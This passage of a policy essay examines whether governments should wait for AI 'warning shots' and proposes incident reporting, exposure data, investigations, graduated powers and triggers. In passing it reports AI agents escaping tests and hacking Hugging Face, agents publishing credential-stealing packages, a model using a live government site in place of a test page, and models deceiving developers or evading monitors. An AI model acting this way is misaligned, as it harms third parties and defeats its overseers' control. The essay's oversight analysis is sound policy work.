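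Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to invest in resilience while they wait. This means limiting the damage from AI whatever form it takes, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA and helping hospitals find flaws in their software. But by 2026 they admitted that governments had done far too little of this. That weakens the case for waiting, because waiting is a much better policy for a government that is building up its defences.

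The asteroid comparison is also too favourable. Astronomers had seven years before the possible impact, nobody had a reason to block their observations, and the asteroid did not change while they watched it. AI researchers, by contrast, depend on companies for much of their evidence, and each new model may behave differently from the last.

### How demands for evidence can cause delay

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that governments that insist on strong evidence before they regulate may never get it. The paper is responding to a broad group of politicians and researchers, including Narayanan and Kapoor, who want such evidence first. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he similarly said that the state's approach had to be based on empirical evidence.

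Their first argument is that the existing evidence is lopsided. In February 2023, Microsoft's chatbot, Bing Chat, threatened some users. Microsoft patched the problem but never published a report on its cause. Researchers also tend to study harms that are easy to measure, and many have taken money from the technology industry. There is no record of an unprecedented harm until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986, and by the rule of three, that record is compatible with a risk of nearly one in three per flight.

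Casper and colleagues also describe a "deny and delay" strategy that industries used in disputes over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. Companies cast doubt on the science and then asked governments to wait until the doubts were gone. A cancer doctor told Congress in 1965 to take "no action unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that demanding scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay".

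This history is a good reason to be suspicious when an AI company asks for more research, but the tobacco comparison has limits. By 1965 the US Surgeon General had concluded that smoking caused lung cancer in men. The evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is much weaker, so people can ask for more evidence in good faith.

The most useful part of their paper distinguishes substantive from process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their AI systems, for example by forbidding a release. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register a model or report incidents. When policymakers lack information, they can have good reason to postpone a substantive rule, which might block something harmless. But they also have a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these rules produce the missing information and usually cost little.

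Casper and colleagues list 15 such measures, including independent risk assessments and whistleblower protections. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine and the United States had fully adopted one.

Companies with no legal duty to keep records have a reason not to look for problems. Lawyers commonly advise them not to put dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer may later read the document to a jury. A company that must document its risks can no longer protect itself by staying ignorant of them.

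Critics of process rules object to the paperwork and fear that reporting will lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that heavier rules would follow only if the reports persuaded policymakers. The second point is a little optimistic, since officials can misread a report or exploit it, but that risk is small compared with knowing almost nothing about what happens inside the companies.

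The two sides agree on more than their rhetoric suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor also support transparency requirements, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly recommends policies that regularly generate evidence. The two sides still disagree about whether to adopt costly substantive rules, such as limits on training or releasing models, while the evidence is weak. The answer depends partly on how likely a useful warning is.

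### What a warning shot needs in order to work

In 2026, some supporters of halting frontier AI development proposed eight criteria for judging whether a warning shot would lead to effective action.

| Criterion | What it means |
|---|---|
| Likely | The event has a realistic chance of happening |
| Timely | It happens while people can still prevent the larger disaster |
| Visceral | It makes a strong impression on people |
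| Sudden | It happens quickly enough that people do not adapt to it step by step |
| Unexpected | It contradicts what people believed, so they can't dismiss it as bad luck |
| Attributed to AI | People believe that AI played a major part, whether or not it did |
| Provokes a backlash | It turns people against further AI development instead of making them want more |
| Response available | Advocates have a well-developed and legitimate policy ready |

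They then graded several kinds of event on the first seven criteria, leaving out the eighth because it depends little on the kind of event.

A pandemic started with AI's help would be visceral, sudden and unexpected, but it would be hard to attribute to AI. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a pathogen designed with AI might show no sign of it. The company whose model was used might have kept no record of the conversation, or might hide it. A backlash against AI is also unlikely, because people would want its help in finding treatments. A severe pandemic could even use up the time left to act, if it overwhelmed governments without slowing AI development.

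Armed forces already use AI, but this is unlikely to cause a backlash. They have adopted it in small steps and partly in secret, and a general who sees a rival's system succeed will probably want a better one. Film of armed robots confronting a crowd would shock people, though they might blame the police or the manufacturer. Ukraine's military credits robots with reducing its casualties by up to 30%, which is an argument for using more of them.

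A cyberattack on essential services would be easier to attribute to AI, since attackers already use AI and sometimes leave clear signs of it. It could also provoke a strong public reaction. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company. The company shut its pipeline, which set off panic buying. A more sophisticated attack in 2015 cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but it made little impression outside the security profession. People have also heard about cyberattacks for years, so another might not surprise them, and AI companies would argue that defenders need better AI too.

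According to the framework, there may never be a warning shot that leads to an adequate response, so governments should act now. This conclusion depends on a narrow definition of success, which counts only responses that restrain AI development. If a pandemic led governments to screen every order for synthetic DNA, the pandemic would fail the framework's backlash test even if the screening prevented the next one. The criteria also describe what it takes for a whole political system to act. A regulator with existing powers needs much less, and California's DMV barred Waymo from freeways after incidents that hurt nobody.

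*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is even more pessimistic, arguing that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt first. Any smaller disaster would therefore come from a weaker system, and companies could claim that the solution was to build a smarter one. The argument assumes that AI will be either too weak to do great harm or too capable to fail at it. Current models are very good at some things and poor at others, so a model might well try something dangerous and fail.

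Even a warning that everyone understands might not slow competing developers. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything and a disaster hurts both sides equally. In a simplified version, suppose a disaster would cause each side a loss of D, and each side puts its probability at 20% whoever wins. The expected loss from a disaster is then 0.2D for winner and loser alike, so a warning that raises D does not change the advantage of winning. If one side instead believes its own AI has only a 10% chance of causing a disaster, against 20% for its rival's, winning reduces that side's expected loss by 0.1D, so a larger D gives it more reason to hurry.

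The paper describes one way a warning could still make racing less attractive, which is by changing the rewards. A disaster could lead governments to make developers pay for the harm they cause, or to share out the winner's profits.

### A worked example

The eight criteria reduce roughly to four steps, and it helps to put numbers on them. The numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that a warning comes in time, a 0.5 chance that people then recognise it, a 0.4 chance that recognition creates enough support for action, and a 0.5 chance that a suitable policy is ready. The chance of success is

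0.7 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.07, or 7%.

One warning therefore has only about a 7% chance of working, even though no single step looks hopeless. With five independent chances, the probability that all five fail is 0.93⁵, or about 70%, so the probability that at least one works is about 30%.

However, the chances may not be independent. People may get used to incidents, so that each one has less effect than the last, or their concern may build. The same obstacle, such as the lack of a workable policy, may also hinder the response to each incident.

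| Assumption about the five warnings | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Each has a 7% chance, independent of the others | 30% |
| People get used to them, and the chance halves each time | 13% |
| Concern builds, and the chance grows by half each time | 65% |
| A suitable policy is ready either for all five or for none | 26% |

If the same obstacle could block the response to every incident, more incidents raise the chance of success only up to a limit. For example, if there is a 50% chance that no policy is ever ready, the chance of success can't exceed 50%, however many warnings come.

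*Warning shots*, an August 2026 essay, argues that governments may act on AI without a catastrophe, because politicians will realise that their own lives are at stake. Its author has seen more and more people become worried about AI over more than 15 years, and very quickly since the start of 2026. The essay also notes that governments took nuclear weapons seriously before anyone had detonated one. But the first governments to understand the danger responded by building the bomb, which makes the example less reassuring.

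Whether a rule can wait depends partly on the chance of a successful warning. Suppose there is a 2% chance that some AI danger is real and would do 1,000 units of harm. A rule made now, on poor information, would avert 40% of the harm, and one made after a successful warning would avert 80%. Acting now averts 0.02 × 0.4 × 1,000 = 8 units on average. With a 30% chance of a successful warning, waiting averts 0.02 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 4.8 units. Waiting also usually avoids the burden of the rule, because a warning comes only if the danger is real. Acting now is better if that burden, measured in the same units, is less than about 3.2.

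If people get used to incidents, that limit rises to about 5.9 units. If concern builds, waiting averts 10.4 units and is better even if the early rule costs nothing. But this comparison assumes that governments must choose between an early rule and a later one. If lawmakers can replace the early rule once they know more, the only loss from acting now is the cost of that rule. Low-cost rules that are easy to change are therefore the strongest candidates for early action.

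### Why people disagree about what counts as a warning

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?* that "warning shot" is a conclusion people draw about an incident. Because nothing terrible has happened yet, one person can say that disaster was close while another says that the danger was overblown. People who promise to take a risk seriously once they see a warning shot therefore haven't said what would convince them.

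Gwern's main example is Bing Chat, which sometimes called itself Sydney. People laughed at its threats because it plainly couldn't carry them out, and the same behaviour in later models no longer seemed new. Investigators of industrial accidents often find that staff had likewise seen a fault many times and carried on because nothing had gone wrong. The Hugging Face breach divided commentators. Fortune published *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) the day after OpenAI's admission, while Klonick (2026) wrote a week later in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out* that hype was steering regulators towards the wrong fixes.

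One remedy is to say in advance what observation would change your mind, but this can fail too. Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, recalls that people in AI safety once agreed they would want to stop if they saw a model deceiving its developers about its aims. When an Anthropic experiment produced such behaviour, experts argued about whether it was what they had meant.

Gwern is right that people can interpret the same near miss differently, but investigators can often narrow the disagreement by finding out why no one was harmed. A near miss shows that a certain failure can begin, and it may also show that a safeguard can stop it. The event is partly reassuring if the safeguard worked as its designers intended, but nearly as worrying as an accident if people escaped harm by luck.

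### Hoping for disasters and using them

Elmore's main objection is that it is callous to hope for a disaster that campaigners are supposed to be preventing. Elmore also doubts that a disaster would help them much. If an AI system killed several thousand intensive-care patients, for example, hospitals would report the deaths at different times and blame power cuts or faulty updates, and most of the public would lose interest before anyone found the real cause. People would understand such an event only if campaigners had already explained the risk, so campaigners have to do that work whether or not they expect a disaster.

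Other advocates reply that incidents will happen anyway, and that it would be foolish not to use them. They suggest preparing policies in advance and publicising the incidents that best support them. Preparing for a disaster one doesn't want is acceptable, but publicising incidents selectively is an ethical problem. A campaigner who mentions only those that favour one policy distorts the evidence, much as a company does when it releases only its reassuring test results.

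The Iraq War is a useful test of this strategy. Buck (2025), who disclaims any expertise on the subject, begins *Lessons from the Iraq War for AI policy* with a group of American conservatives who had wanted to overthrow Iraq's government since 1997. George W. Bush promised a "humble" foreign policy when he ran for president, and the group's allies were one of several factions in his administration. After al-Qaeda attacked the United States on 11 September 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney was terrified that terrorists would use biological or chemical weapons next. Iraq had no part in the attacks, but they made it much easier for people who already wanted to invade Iraq to argue their case, and the United States invaded in 2003.

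The public had not been demanding an invasion of Iraq. Buck writes that officials promoted the idea first, citing weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. After the invasion, they dismissed most of the Iraqi army and government, which badly damaged the attempt to rebuild the country. The war later hurt the careers of politicians who had supported it.

Buck concludes from the Iraq war that an AI disaster could empower a faction whose plan is only loosely related to what happened, and that the faction might choose badly or carry out its plan incompetently. The supplement *Will there be warning shots?* treats the war as a more hopeful precedent. If politicians could use an al-Qaeda attack to justify overthrowing Iraq's government, perhaps they could use a minor AI disaster to justify banning superintelligence.

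The comparison supports the claim that prepared groups have an advantage after a shock, although one famous case can't show how often they succeed. It also gives no reason to think that the best-prepared policy will be a good one. Those who wanted the Iraq war were ready to argue for it but had prepared badly for what came afterwards. The State Department had drawn up plans for governing Iraq, but the officials in charge made little use of them.

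The war also suggests a test for using a crisis honestly, which is whether the event is evidence of the danger the policy addresses. Al-Qaeda's attack was about equally likely whether or not Iraq had banned weapons, so by Bayes' theorem it should have barely changed anyone's estimate that Iraq had them. It was good evidence that terrorists could kill thousands of people, and so a good reason to secure aircraft. A criminal using a chatbot to plan a cyberattack would be a reason to improve defences against misuse. It would be much weaker evidence that AI systems will escape human control, and campaigners who present it as proof may lose the public's trust before they have better evidence.

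### When learning from failure works

The strongest argument for waiting is that trial and error made cars, aircraft and many other technologies much safer. It worked because the failures were frequent enough to learn from, societies survived them, engineers could find the causes, and people had time to make changes before something worse happened.

*Will there be warning shots?* describes how NASA learned from the fire that killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts in January 1967. Engineers traced the fire to its probable source, worn wiring near a leaky coolant pipe, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. They redesigned the spacecraft, and six of the next seven missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. By contrast, when an AI model misbehaves, its developer often retrains it until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what caused it. Developers can still learn from failures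 by finding and fixing many of the human mistakes around a model, such as missing safeguards.

Some AI risks meet the four conditions much better than others.

| Risk | Frequent? | Survivable? | Understood? | Time to act afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi faults | Yes | Yes, for society | Usually | Yes |
| Cyberattacks using AI | Yes | Usually | Often | Probably, but less as AI improves |
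| A pandemic started with AI's help | No | Not for many of its victims | Perhaps never | Uncertain |
| Permanent loss of control over a very capable AI | No | Possibly not | Only partly, from smaller failures | Probably not |

Governments can reasonably begin with light rules for robotaxis, provided they actually tighten them as they learn more. Tesla's Autopilot met all four conditions, but regulators still took years to act.

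A government can't wait for a permanent loss of control over AI to learn about the risk, so it has to rely on tests, smaller failures and companies' internal records. Much of that evidence will never reach the government unless it requires companies to collect and report it beforehand.

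## How could governments prepare a proportionate response in advance?

Besides evidence, officials need people who can investigate an incident, powers that suit problems of different sizes, and rules for when to start and stop using those powers. In the summer of 2026, the US government had very little of this for AI.

### Lessons from three crises

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, examines why some crises lead to lasting rules and others don't. It compares the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attack of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic.

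The 2008 financial crisis hit all the major economies at once, and officials broadly understood how trouble at one bank spread to others. Central banks and finance ministries already existed and could act quickly. Governments then agreed on the Basel III rules, which make banks hold more capital, and set up the Financial Stability Board to watch for new dangers.

WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day and cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not reached them in time. Britain later centralised its response to cyberattacks, but few international rules followed because no international body was responsible for the problem.

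COVID-19 did far more harm than either, with more than 7 million deaths in the official count, but it produced few lasting international institutions or agreements. Countries argued about where it came from, many people distrusted the experts, and the World Health Organization had no power to enforce anything.

Chatham House concludes that a crisis is most likely to produce lasting rules under four conditions:

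- People agree on what the problem is.
- The harm falls on all the major powers.
- The relevant experts have the public's trust.
- Institutions that can coordinate a response already exist.

Three cases provide only weak support for four conditions. The financial crisis met all four, so we can't tell from it which ones mattered, and the researchers already knew how each crisis had turned out. A rule can also last without being proportionate, and the paper deliberately doesn't judge what good AI rules would be. The condition about existing institutions has the most support from other cases, because the fastest freezes of cars and chatbots also came from officials who already had the power to act.

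Chatham House also recommends drafting agreements before a crisis. Its example is an American-led plan to phase down hydrofluorocarbons, gases used in refrigeration. The draft was ready years before countries adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016. But a text written early may not fit the crisis that comes, as the AI Kill Switch Act showed. It is safer to prepare tools that would help in many kinds of incident, and five seem especially promising.

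### Reporting incidents and near misses

A reporting duty mainly corrects underreaction, since officials can't respond to a warning they never receive. The table compares the main duties on frontier AI developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | Since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
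| Who must report | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Frontier developers | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" |
| What they must report | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | Catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control | "Serious incidents", defined by the harm they lead to |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |

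Illinois has a similar law that takes effect at the start of 2027.

In incident-reporting laws, the definition of an incident matters more than the reporting deadline. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 did not apply to the Hugging Face break-in. LawAI's proposals for amending SB 53, which appear alongside its *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, explain the gap. Under SB 53, a loss of control or the theft of a model counts only if it kills or injures someone. The category for catastrophic risk requires 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers a model that deceives its developer, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which a developer can hardly judge with confidence.

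OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, although it is unclear whether the law required this. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property, which seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they aren't binding. The Act may also apply only to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never intended to release the main model involved. According to LawAI, OpenAI did not report an earlier incident in May 2026, when its agents flooded a public library of Ruby code with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

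LawAI's remedy is to list events that anyone can observe, such as a model getting past its developer's controls or attacking a computer on its own, and to require a report whether or not harm results. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from an AI policy research group, also recommends requiring reports of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. California may adopt something similar. Its *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), also issued in September, told state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including a new definition of a reportable incident. The Governor of California announced the state's next steps in November in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

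*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the sort of event a near-miss rule should catch. An Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic reported the episode itself. Nobody was harmed, but a model that uses a live government website in place of a test page could do real damage on another site.

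Near misses also provide much more data than disasters do. If one in 100 escapes from a test environment does serious harm, there will probably have been about 100 escapes by the time one has done so. A single event, such as Uber's fatal crash, leaves the true rate uncertain by a factor of more than 200. For 100 events, the exact 95% limits are about 81 and 122. Governments could therefore use near-miss reports to estimate the rate of escapes to within roughly 20%, but not to estimate what share of future escapes will do harm.

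A reporting system can fail by covering too few people. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, cite a University of Toronto demonstration that freely available models can power a worm, a program that spreads itself between devices. If a criminal released such a worm, the model's developer might not know. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, recommend combining mandatory reports from companies with voluntary ones and reports from the public. They found that healthcare's reliance on voluntary reports had left some incidents unrecorded and produced data that researchers could not compare.

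### Counting use as well as incidents

Incident reports without exposure data can lead governments to overreact or underreact. Suppose developers report 10 escapes in the first half of a year and 20 in the second. If their agents worked 1 million hours in the first half and 4 million in the second, the rate fell from 10 to 5 per million hours. If the hours stayed the same, the rate doubled.

Besides usage, raw incident counts depend on how often people notice and report a problem, as Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Because a single entry can describe many cases, they estimated that the 2025 entries covered between about 10,000 and 110,000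 cases. The increase was therefore either sixfold or at least 5,000-fold, depending on whether you count entries or cases, and neither figure shows whether chatbots became more dangerous per conversation.

Developers should therefore report how many hours their agents worked, how many of those hours involved access to outside networks, and what share of the hours monitoring software covered. The last figure matters because a company that starts looking for escapes will find more of them, so without it the most careful developer could look like the most dangerous.

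Companies may object that these figures reveal business secrets. A regulator can address this by keeping each company's numbers confidential and publishing only totals. Companies might also pad their numbers with hours in which agents did nothing risky, but a standard definition and occasional audits would make that harder. Some uses will still be impossible to measure. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100.

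### Will companies report their own failures?

A company may not volunteer a report to an agency that will fine it for what it reports. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, examined nine safety-critical industries and found that few reporting systems successfully combine learning with punishment. OpenAI's experience may make other companies cautious about reporting. The company identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face attack in July, and in November California's attorney general sued it, blaming the break-in on its lack of safeguards (LAist, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026).

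The incentive is easy to write down. A company that cares only about money will report an incident if

R < q × K,

where R is what reporting would cost it, q is the chance that officials would otherwise find out, and K is what concealment would cost if they did. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. If q is 20%, the fine discourages concealment only when reporting costs less than $200,000, and defending a lawsuit can easily cost more than that. The company's reputation adds to K, and so does the risk of losing a permit, as Cruise discovered.

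Governments can change all three terms. Protection for whistleblowers raises q, and a much larger fine for concealment raises K. GovAI and LawAI also favour safe harbours, which lower R by protecting companies that report promptly. American aviation has a safe harbour for individuals, under which a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to NASA can usually avoid a penalty. It doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

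An AI safe harbour should be similarly narrow. It could stop regulators from fining a company on the basis of its own promptly filed report, while leaving victims free to sue and prosecutors free to pursue recklessness. If it covered more than that, a company could take unreasonable risks and then escape the consequences by filing a report.

### Independent investigation

An investigation can correct both overreaction and underreaction, since it may show that a fault is narrower than officials feared or that it affects products nobody had thought to restrict. In January 2025 a passenger jet and an army helicopter collided near Washington, killing 67 people. Within about six weeks, the NTSB recommended closing a helicopter route whenever planes were using one runway, which handled about 5% of the airport's flights, according to PBS. Halting all flights would have been far more disruptive,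 and reopening the route unchanged would have left the danger in place.

AI has no equivalent. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, notes that state laws require companies to report incidents but don't specify what investigation follows or what evidence companies must keep. LawAI wants California to be able to compel records and testimony, examine the systems with outside experts, and make developers preserve evidence for five years. Common Dreams reports that two advocates, Arnold and Llerena, have made a similar federal proposal modelled on the NTSB. They would allow investigations only after clear triggers, limit each one to the incident, and protect some confidential information.

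Congress could also investigate incidents itself. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, a brief for the Brennan Center for Justice, Toh (2026) argues that the government should evaluate systemic failures to guide meaningful regulation. That is a better aim than finding one culpable employee or faulty model, since the Hugging Face break-in had several causes. But a hearing every few months is a poor substitute for an investigation by engineers with access to the logs.

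An investigative body can fail if it depends on the goodwill of the people it might embarrass. The United States created a Cyber Safety Review Board in 2022, partly on the NTSB's model, but it could not compel evidence. In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the board's members while they were investigating a Chinese intrusion into American phone networks. *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that members of both parties proposed a new board during the outages of November 2026. The new board would be more useful than the last one if its members had fixed terms and it had the power to demand documents.

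Investigations can also be slow, and officials and companies can ignore the results. The NTSB took 20 months to finish its report on Uber's crash, and Tesla disregarded a recommendation the NTSB made in 2017. An AI investigator should therefore publish preliminary findings within weeks, and regulators should have to say publicly whether they accept each recommendation.

### Powers between doing nothing and a full halt

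An official whose only power is to shut down a service may use it on a small problem or hesitate too long over a large one. A better law would offer several measures:

- making the company preserve evidence and answer questions
- barring one activity, such as testing agents that can reach outside networks
- switching off a feature, or limiting it to vetted customers
- halting the whole model

California's order keeping Waymo off freeways is a middle step, while the export-control order of June 2026 cut off all users of two Anthropic models.

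Milder measures need less evidence to justify them. Suppose a $10 billion cyberattack might happen in the coming month. Banning networked tests would cost $5 million a month and avert 60% of the expected harm. Under the decision rule, the ban is worthwhile if the chance of the attack exceeds 5 / (0.6 × 10,000), or about 0.08%. A full halt would avert 90% of the expected harm but cost $600 million for the month, at the $20 million a day assumed for Anthropic's suspension. It is better than doing nothing only if the chance of the attack exceeds 6.7%, about 80 times the threshold for the ban.

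The main risk is that officials will keep choosing the mildest measure because nobody objects to it. A regulator could, for example, have spent years asking Tesla for better driver monitoring without requiring it. The law should let officials go straight to a stronger measure when the evidence supports it, and require them to explain their decision if a milder measure fails and they don't go further.

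Officials also need to know where the fault is before they can choose a narrow measure. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated crises in which governments had to rely on whatever information the developer chose to share. The power to demand answers is therefore the most important item on the list, even though it is not itself a restriction.

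### Triggers agreed beforehand

A trigger ties a stated response to a stated condition, so officials don't have to argue for acting during the incident. Large banks have worked under such a system since the financial crisis. Supervisors score them on measures such as size, complexity and links with other banks. As Chatham House notes, a bank whose score passes a threshold automatically faces closer supervision, planning requirements and a capital surcharge.

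This reduces delay because nobody has to persuade a finance minister that a popular bank has become dangerous. It also discourages overreaction if the law specifies the size of the response. But banks have learned to shrink some positions at year-end, when supervisors take the measurements. In 2024 the Basel Committee, which designs the scores, proposed using averages over the year instead.

The thresholds can also miss dangerous cases. Silicon Valley Bank was much too small to be on the list of globally important banks, but when it collapsed in March 2023, the US government guaranteed all its deposits to prevent a wider panic. SB 53 already has the same weakness in AI law. Its reporting duty applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and LawAI expects developers to soon build models below that threshold that are more capable than today's best.

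Triggers based on what a model does should hold up better than ones based on its size. For example, a rule could require a developer to pause all similar tests whenever an agent enters a computer without permission, until the developer finds the cause. A company might try to avoid a pause by not looking for such incidents, so the rule must also require monitoring.

Some false alarms are acceptable if the automatic response is cheap. Suppose a pause costs $200,000 and would avert half the harm from a $10 billion attack. It would pay for itself even if only one alarm in 25,000 came before such an attack. Shutting down a model with millions of users would require far better evidence, so people should decide on expensive measures like this rather than leave them to an automatic trigger.

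Governments also need triggers for responding to incidents that cross borders, since the European exercises showed that international negotiation was too slow during a crisis. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Schwab, Gomez and colleagues think governments can design thresholds that identify the incidents requiring joint action. Rival governments may still disagree about whether an incident has passed the threshold, just as they disagreed about the origins of COVID-19.

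### Expiry dates and reviews

Emergency measures tend to stay in force after the evidence no longer supports them. If a measure has an expiry date, it ends unless officials renew it, so those who want to keep it have to justify it. Both export-control orders and city bans could have included an expiry date.

An expiry date doesn't guarantee a serious review. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974, within days of the Birmingham pub bombings. Parliament kept renewing or replacing it for more than 25 years, and then passed a permanent law. Legislators who fear blame for the next attack have a strong reason to vote for renewal regardless of the evidence.

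Expiry dates can also end useful rules. A 2015 American law protected companies from some lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks. It had wide support, but it lapsed at the end of September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over the budget. Congress revived it about six weeks later. A reporting duty for AI could lapse in the same way when officials needed it.

Governments should treat restrictions and information duties differently. A freeze should expire after a few weeks unless the regulator publishes reasons for extending it. Reporting and investigation should continue indefinitely, with a review every two or three years. Reviewers should also consider whether the restriction is too weak, because otherwise the procedure can only loosen rules.

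### One incident from start to finish

Suppose a developer is testing a new version of a model it already sells. One of its agents escapes and enters the computers of a company that schedules hospital appointments. It copies some passwords but does no other damage. If all five tools were in place, the response might go like this.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| Hour 1 | Monitoring software detects the break-in. The trigger requires the developer to pause all networked tests of the model and preserve its logs. |
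| Hour 4 | The developer tells the scheduling company which accounts to lock. |
| Hour 24 | The developer sends the regulator a short notice, with its earlier near misses and the hours its agents have worked. |
| Hour 30 | The regulator bars networked tests of the model for 21 days but leaves the product on sale. |
| Day 3 | The developer files a full report, and the regulator sends other developers a confidential alert. |
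| Week 3 | Investigators find the same fault in the version on sale. The regulator renews the order and has the developer switch off unattended internet use for customers for 60 days. |
| Month 3 | Outside testers confirm that a correction works, and the restrictions end. |
| Month 6 | Reports from all developers show whether the rate of escapes has fallen. |
| Month 12 | The investigators publish their final report, and the legislature reviews the trigger. |

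At hour 24, the regulator uses the exposure data to compare the developer with the industry. The notice lists three earlier escapes in 600,000 agent-hours, while the industry average is one in 2 million. At the average rate, the developer would be expected to have had 0.3 escapes, and the chance of three or more would be about 0.4%. This developer probably has an unusual problem, so the regulator raises its estimate of the probability of a $10 billion attack in the coming month to 1%.

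By week 3 the estimate is 10%, because customers also have the faulty version. Limiting tests would then avert only 10% of the harm, but limiting tests and switching off the feature would avert 80%. After the correction, the estimate falls to 0.02%. The table shows the expected harm averted minus the cost, in millions of dollars a month.

| Stage | Limit on tests | Limit on tests and feature off | Full halt |
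|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 30 | 60 − 5 = 55 | 70 − 100 = −30 | 90 − 600 = −510 |
| Week 3 | 100 − 5 = 95 | 800 − 100 = 700 | 900 − 600 = 300 |
| Month 3 | 0.2 − 5 = −4.8 | 1.6 − 100 = −98.4 | 1.8 − 600 = −598.2 |

These invented numbers illustrate why the middle options are valuable. A regulator that could only halt the model would have to do nothing at hour 30. In week 3 it would be right to order the halt, but the net result would be $400 million worse than switching off one feature.

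### Harm that leaves no time for steps

This response depends on the developer noticing the break-in within an hour. OpenAI took about ten days to trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Rep. Ted Lieu's office pointed out that the agents had roamed the internet unchecked for four days. If they had been doing something irreversible, even a well-prepared order from a regulator would have come too late.

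Automatic monitoring would shorten the delay, but some harms could be done within minutes, and a capable model might evade the monitor. Precautions against these risks have to be in place before the test begins. A developer could run its most dangerous tests only on computers with no physical connection to a network, and have an outside expert approve the arrangements. If an incident still occurred and nobody could yet rule out irreversible harm, the regulator should start with a full halt and relax it as the evidence improved.

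Such precautions are expensive because they apply to every dangerous test, including the great majority that would have gone well. Suppose they cost $1 million a test, companies run 200 such tests a year, and the precautions would prevent half the risk of a $1 trillion disaster. The total cost of $200 million a year is worth paying if the annual chance of that disaster without the precautions is above 0.04%. Nobody can measure a probability that small, so governments will have to decide on these precautions without the kind of evidence the other tools are designed to collect.
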